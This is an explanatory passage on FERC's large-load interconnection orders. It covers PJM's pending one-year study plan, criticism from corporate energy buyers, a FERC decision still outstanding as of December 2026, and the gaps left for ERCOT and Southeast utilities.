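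Grid operators could ask for 90 more days. Five had submitted new rules by 19 November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM filed its plan to study loads and power plants together, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and making costs public (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

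PJM's one-year study would still take at least four times as long as FERC suggested. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow connections for power plants and customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want fast connections. According to PJM Inside Lines, an initial screening would give developers and customers useful results before they have to commit money.

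As of early December 2026, FERC had not ruled on PJM's plan. PJM asked for 60 days of public comment and a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's earlier plan for cutting off large loads, so approval is uncertain. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency will write the rules itself if the grid operators' proposals fall short (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

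The orders don't cover ERCOT, where Senate Bill 6 sets the terms, or utilities in the Southeast, which FERC only encouraged to follow them. In Georgia, a data center that wants to connect early by cutting its power use still has to negotiate with the utility, as OpenAI did for its site near Savannah.
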